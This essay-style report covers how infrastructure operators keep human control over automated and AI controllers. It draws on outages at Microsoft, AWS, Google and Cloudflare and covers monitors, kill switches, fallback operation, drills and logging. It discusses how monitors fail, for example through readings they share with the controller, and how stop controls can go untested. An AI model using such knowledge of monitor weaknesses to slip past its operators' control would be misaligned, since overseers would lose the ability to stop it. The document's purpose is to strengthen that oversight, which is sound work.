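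ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) quotes a post by Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna that attributes the outage to three factors, none of which had caused an outage by itself. A software fix in July had introduced a defect that made servers stop responding under certain kinds of heavy load. About 15 hours before the outage, the Teams messaging service moved to the gateway that also served email, as a routine measure to keep Teams running. An unrelated problem had also taken nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service.

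When traffic peaked in the United States, some servers stopped responding. Microsoft's traffic management system automatically redirected their users to healthy servers, as designed. But the redirected traffic made the remaining servers more likely to fail in the same way, as Lamanna explains in Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*. In less than two hours, more than 80% were unresponsive. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which summarises the company's later report, gives that figure for North America only.

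The failures accelerated because each server that failed shifted its load onto the rest. If 100 servers share a load equally and 14 are out of service, each of the others carries 16% more than usual. If ten more fail, the increase rises to 32%. With 80 out, each of the remaining 20 would have to carry five times its normal load. Redirecting traffic is the right response to one broken server, but it makes things worse when servers are failing from heavy load.

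Microsoft had divided the gateway into separate sections to contain failures. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, this didn't work because of another problem, which Lamanna didn't describe. Recovery was slow because waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed each server that came back. Engineers had to write an update that removed the defect, then take servers out of service in groups to install it. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours.

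AI didn't cause this outage. LBC's *Microsoft ‘deeply sorry’ for disruption caused by major global outage* quotes Microsoft's statement that it was a technical issue "not related to cyber or AI / agents". El Cronista reports that the company's later review also ruled out the use of AI tools. The case is still relevant because an AI controller that redirects traffic would depend on the same assumption that the remaining servers can take the load.

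Belter and Głąbowski's proposal might have helped only if someone had written down a suitable assumption. Microsoft didn't know about the defect, so nobody could have listed the load that would trigger it. A cruder rule might have worked, such as redirecting traffic only while fewer than 20% of servers are down. Beyond that point, the system would have turned some users away to protect the servers still running, which might have kept the failure from spreading to everyone else.

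Microsoft plans similar changes. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that the company will change how it distributes traffic to prevent cascading failures, divide the gateway's capacity, and shrink the zones in which a failure can spread.

### Is the monitor one more system to understand?

Staff who struggle to understand an AI controller may reasonably object to adding a second automated system to monitor it. They would have to know when the monitor will step in and what the network will do afterwards. The monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. Microsoft's Azure cloud had a major outage in October 2025 after a faulty configuration change, and ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* reports that the mechanisms meant to catch such a change failed because of a software bug.

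The usual reply is that a monitor can be much smaller than the controller it watches, and therefore easier to verify. Almohammedi and colleagues' monitor supports this, since apart from the twin it consists of one threshold and three stored numbers. An engineer could likewise test a rule that switches controllers at 68 milliseconds by feeding it false readings, without knowing how the AI controller makes decisions.

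But a small monitor needs its own measurements, because a fault in readings it shares with the AI controller can make both fail at once. Suppose the controller would breach the latency bound once every 100 days, and the monitor fails to prevent one breach in 100. If their failures are independent, customers experience a breach about every 27 years. If both instead use the same delay readings, and a fault in those readings makes both fail once every 1,000 days, customers experience a breach about every two and a half years, however carefully the engineers verified the monitor's code.

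The reply is weaker for a system that checks for conflicts between controllers. Twenty controllers form 190 pairs that could interact, and 50 form 1,225. The system also needs an accurate record of what each decision depends on. It could become as hard to understand as the controllers, although Belter and Głąbowski suggest limiting each check to controllers that share resources.

An operator can avoid some of this complexity by giving each controller a wider safety margin. For example, the operator might let the energy-saving controller switch off a fibre only if the other fibre would stay less than half full. In the fibre example, the remaining fibre would have been 60% full, so this rule would have kept both on and the rerouted traffic would have fitted. The operator would pay for more electricity, but its staff could easily understand the rule.

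## Stopping the automation and running the service without it

When no automatic check corrects a failing controller, staff have to stop it and run the service another way. AWS engineers had to do this in October 2025, when a program that normally repaired its own faults entered a state it couldn't recover from.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, a fault in conventional automation, not a learned model, left software unable to find the DynamoDB database service in AWS's northern Virginia region. Many other AWS products rely on DynamoDB, and the disruption that followed lasted more than 14 hours.

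Software finds DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), a directory that turns a name into the numeric addresses of machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program that keep DynamoDB's entries up to date. A planner checks the machines that receive requests and regularly writes a new plan listing the machines to use and each one's share of the traffic. Three enactors copy the latest plan into the directory, and they run independently so that one can fail without stopping the others.

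That night, two enactors got in each other's way:

1. One enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The planner kept writing newer plans, and a faster enactor applied one of them everywhere.
3. The delayed enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
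4. The faster enactor began its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now the active one, and every address in the main entry disappeared.

With the active plan gone, no enactor could apply another, so people had to repair the directory:

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The addresses disappear |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the outage to DynamoDB's DNS entries |
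| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair tools the engineers need |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers have restored all the entries |
| 2:40 a.m. | Customers can connect again, as outdated copies of the entries expire |

AWS then disabled the planner and the enactors worldwide. Before switching them back on, it intended to fix the race condition between enactors and add protections against applying a wrong plan. Checking the plan's age again just before each write would probably have helped.

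Disabling the automation everywhere prevented the same fault from occurring in another region, but AWS calls this automation crucial for adding capacity, handling broken hardware and spreading traffic efficiently. The longer such automation is off, the more of this work people have to do themselves or leave undone.

### Four ways to stop a controller

An operator can stop a controller in at least four ways, which differ in what happens to actions already under way:

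| Stop | What runs the service afterwards | Actions already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Pause new actions | The current settings | They finish, or freeze halfway |
| Restore the last good configuration | Earlier settings | They may overwrite the restored settings unless staff cancel them |
| Switch to fixed rules | Simple rules, such as equal shares of traffic | The rules start from whatever state the actions left |
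| Operate manually | Staff | Staff have to find each one, then finish or reverse it |

Pausing the automation is the quickest way to stop it, but the pause has to reach every program that can still act. If AWS had paused only the planner that night, the delayed enactor could still have applied its old plan. A pause can also do harm if it interrupts an action partway, such as after a controller has closed one route but before it has opened another. The controller should therefore finish or undo the action before it stops.

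Restoring an earlier configuration undoes mistakes and prevents new ones, provided a usable copy exists. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for other companies' websites, had a global outage in November 2025 after a faulty update to a learned model that detects bots. Its systems now reject data they can't read and keep using the old version. If there is no old version, the bot detector lets traffic through unchecked, because the company prefers some unwanted traffic to an outage.

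Fixed rules can take over automatically, as in the Simplex design, or staff can switch to them. Manual operation gives staff the most freedom, but they can't make a million decisions a day, so they would have to choose a few settings that work tolerably for hours without adjustment.

Staff can also stop one function and leave the rest running. Later in the AWS outage, new servers went into service before their network settings had reached them. They alternately failed and passed health checks, so the automation kept removing working equipment from service. At 9:36 a.m., engineers disabled the automatic removal. The healthy equipment returned to service and the connection errors ended. They turned automatic removal back on at 2:09 p.m., and AWS planned to limit how much capacity the function could remove.

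### How long the service can run without its controller

Stopping a controller is safe only if:

time the service stays within acceptable limits without it > time staff need to take over

Google failed this condition by a wide margin in June 2019, again with conventional automation. According to Google Cloud (2019), a maintenance program mistakenly shut down the network's control software in several places at once. The network kept running on its last settings for several minutes, as Google had designed it to. Engineers got their first alert two minutes after the shutdown, and customers began to notice problems after two to four minutes. The engineers needed 76 minutes to find the cause and halt the program.

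Stopping the automation didn't restore the service, because the earlier shutdown had also destroyed configuration data, which engineers then had to rebuild. Full service returned more than three hours later. Google planned to store a copy of the configuration, which it expected would make recovery about ten times faster, and to let the network run longer on its last settings.

An operator can estimate in advance how long the service will stay within its limits after a stop and how long staff will need to take over. Suppose an AI controller spreads traffic over several routes into a city, and staff pause it after noticing odd changes. The busiest route is carrying 70 gigabits a second, and its traffic is growing by 1 gigabit a second every minute. Delay will pass the latency bound when the route reaches 90 gigabits a second, so staff have 20 minutes. An engineer needs 5 minutes to log in through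 the emergency system, 15 to work out what the controller has changed, and 10 to move traffic by hand. That adds up to 30 minutes, so the stop isn't safe.

| Preparation | Time within limits | Time to take over | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | No |
| Spare capacity: the route never carries more than 55 at this hour | 35 minutes | 30 minutes | Yes |
| Lower service level: video quality drops when the controller stops, cutting traffic by a fifth | 42 minutes | 30 minutes | Yes |
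| A ready list of the controller's recent changes, which saves ten minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | No |
| Spare capacity and the list | 35 minutes | 20 minutes | Yes |

Lowering video quality gains the most time and costs nothing until someone stops the controller, but every customer watching will notice it. Spare capacity costs money every day and, on its own, leaves a margin of only five minutes, which staff could use up resetting a forgotten password.

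Whether staff can safely pause the controller also depends on the time of day. At three in the morning, when traffic is falling, they could pause it without any preparation. An operator that has tested this only at night doesn't know whether it would be safe at five in the afternoon. If pausing is unsafe at some hours, staff need another way to stop the controller then, such as switching immediately to fixed rules.

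### Access, thresholds and staffing

Staff can't take over through a system that has failed along with the controller. In 2019, Google's engineers had trouble using their diagnostic tools because the tools relied on a congested network, and some had to travel to secure facilities as part of the backup plan. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so an outage of those products could lock out the people who had to fix them. Only a handful of employees could use the emergency route into these systems, and it gave access to few tools. After its outages in late 2025, the company built backup authorisation methods for 18 key services and let more staff use them.

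North America's grid standards have long required this kind of independence for control centres. NERC's *Standard EOP-008-1* requires that the primary and backup functions not depend on each other. A later version, WECC's *EOP-008-2*, gives companies at most two hours to get the backup fully working. Since a grid can collapse much faster than that, the standard also requires a process for what staff do in the meantime.

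Staff also need to know when to stop using the AI. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety limit. They want every AI-enabled process in operational technology to have a failsafe that reverts to traditional automation or manual control, and the operator's existing incident plans to include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. The operator should also record a known good state, so that staff can recognise when to restore the system from a backup.

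For the city's traffic controller, the thresholds might be three reversed changes within an hour, or two minutes without measurements from a route. They have to trip early enough to leave staff time to take over, but if they are too sensitive, staff will often run the service in a worse mode for no reason. The grid standard requires procedures that specify who may decide to switch to the backup, so an engineer doesn't have to find a manager at night.

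The operator also needs enough people on shift with the skill to run the service by hand. Suppose a network is divided into six regions, and one engineer can manage two of them by hand. With two engineers on the night shift, two regions would have to run on fixed rules until a third engineer arrived. If the engineers have lost practice since the AI took over, each might manage only one region, leaving four on fixed rules.

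### When someone else stops the AI

When an operator rents its AI model, someone else may decide to stop it. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* reports that Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't reliably identify foreign users in real time. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the order arrived in the afternoon and that Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

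Neither account mentions any infrastructure that depended on these models. But an operator whose repair agent used Fable 5 would have had hours at most to prepare, and then needed its fallback for 18 days. A plan that relies on engineers working double shifts might last only a weekend. CISA and its partners suggest asking vendors whether their products can run on the operator's own premises or without constant access to the vendor's cloud. Either capability would protect against some stops of this kind.

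The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 and that has not become law, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. The government would also have to consider gentler steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version, and whether a step could disrupt critical infrastructure. If the government ordered a shutdown, the AI company would have to notify operators and users as far as practicable, but the bill does not guarantee them time to switch to a fallback.

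### Whether drills help

An operator probably needs both live drills and simulator practice. A drill on the live service tests the real passwords, equipment and people, but a mistake can affect customers, so operators tend to choose a quiet hour and a mild fault. In a simulator, staff can practise handling severe faults set at the worst time of day.

The earlier version of the grid standard requires a yearly test that measures how long the changeover takes and runs the backup for at least two continuous hours. The two-hour run can reveal problems that appear only after the takeover, such as a backup that slowly falls behind on its work.

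Cloudflare held small team exercises and then, on 7 April 2026, a drill with more than 200 staff. It claims such drills give engineers the "muscle memory" to use emergency access under pressure. This is plausible, but the company published no takeover times from before and after the drill, so its account doesn't show how much difference practice made.

The AWS outage provides some indirect evidence. Once DynamoDB was back, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had to re-register a huge number of them. The registrations took so long that they expired before they were complete, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS states that engineers had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. They tried several remedies for almost two hours. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new work and restarting parts of the system, and 74 minutes later all the servers were registered.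 A rehearsed procedure might have saved much of those two hours, and AWS planned to test this recovery process. But this is one case, and nobody knows whether a drill would have included that failure.

An operator can collect better evidence by timing its own drills, as the grid standard requires. It should change the fault each time, because if takeover time falls from 30 minutes to 20 over three drills with the same fault, staff may have learned only how to handle that fault. CISA and its partners also recommend training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or a machine's vibration, and to know what to do when the output is wrong. A drill could test whether staff make these checks by feeding the controller a false reading and timing how long they take to notice.

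### Records for reconstructing what happened

After the service is back, the operator still has to explain the failure to regulators and customers. It needs five kinds of record, which the AWS outage illustrates:

| Record | What an investigator would look for |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Which plan each enactor had, and when it checked the plan's age |
| Actions | When each enactor changed the entry, and when the clean-up deleted the plan |
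| Identity | Which of the three enactors took each action |
| Authority | Which rule allowed the clean-up to delete plans, and whether it protected the active one |
| System state | Which plan was active just before the deletion |

The record of system state is easy to overlook. Without it, an investigator would see a routine clean-up deleting an outdated plan, as designed. The deletion was harmful only because that plan had just become the active one.

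For an AI agent, the inputs also include its instructions, the model version and whatever it had retrieved or remembered. CISA and its partners recommend giving the AI a separate identity and logging its inputs and outputs with timestamps. The authority record should show which permission the agent used and who granted it. In the dispute over Kiro, such a record would show who had set the engineer's permissions.

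Operators have to store these records where the failure can't affect them. Google's 2019 outage also disrupted its monitoring, so the company could only estimate how long heavy data losses had lasted on the service that links customers' own networks to Google's. Stopping the automation can also destroy evidence. Restarting an agent may erase its working memory, so staff should copy that memory first if they have time. The AI Kill Switch Act would require an AI company to preserve the model and its operating data after a shutdown order.

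AWS promises to publish a summary of the causes and planned remedies after major outages, and keeps each summary available for at least five years. Outsiders can learn a great deal from these summaries, including about the race between enactors. But AWS chooses what to include, so a regulator needs the underlying records to check them.

### A stop control that nobody has used

On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare caused an outage by using a kill switch. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers wanted to turn off an internal testing tool and used a switch designed to disable misbehaving rules quickly. They had used the switch several times before and followed the standard procedure, but had never applied it to this type of rule. The switch disabled the rule correctly, but a years-old bug caused other code to crash when it tried to read the rule's missing result. Websites accounting for roughly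 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles returned errors for about 25 minutes.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly favours kill switches, because every system eventually behaves unexpectedly and staff then need to be able to change it while it is running. But a kill switch is itself software, and it can fail in conditions in which nobody has tested it.

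A fast stop can also spread its own faults quickly. Cloudflare's switch took effect across the whole network within seconds, and so did the error. A slower stop leaves the original fault running for longer. During a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, but the "red button" to disable the faulty part was not ready until about 25 minutes and took 40 to take effect everywhere, as TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the faulty code had never run during its gradual introduction because nothing had triggered it. An operator could try a stop on a small part of the network first, but only if stopping the rest can wait.

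An operator that has never used its stop control may still have effective control if engineers have tested the stop as they would test a protective relay. If nobody has tested it, the operator has only formal control, because staff have the authority to stop the AI but don't know whether the stop will work.

The law doesn't necessarily require operators to test whether they can run a service by hand. Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) originally required organisations that use AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time. It also required them to test a plan for operating without the AI. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that legislators removed the shutdown requirement. The enacted law, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial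 intelligence system* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the organisation writes after deploying the AI.

Operators have good reason to hesitate before testing the stop, since the test can cause the outage it is meant to prevent. They can reduce this risk by starting in a simulator, then stopping the controller in one small region on a quiet morning with extra staff on duty, and only later trying a busier hour. Operators who consider even the quiet-morning test too dangerous should assume that they can't safely stop the controller in an emergency, and give it less authority until they can.
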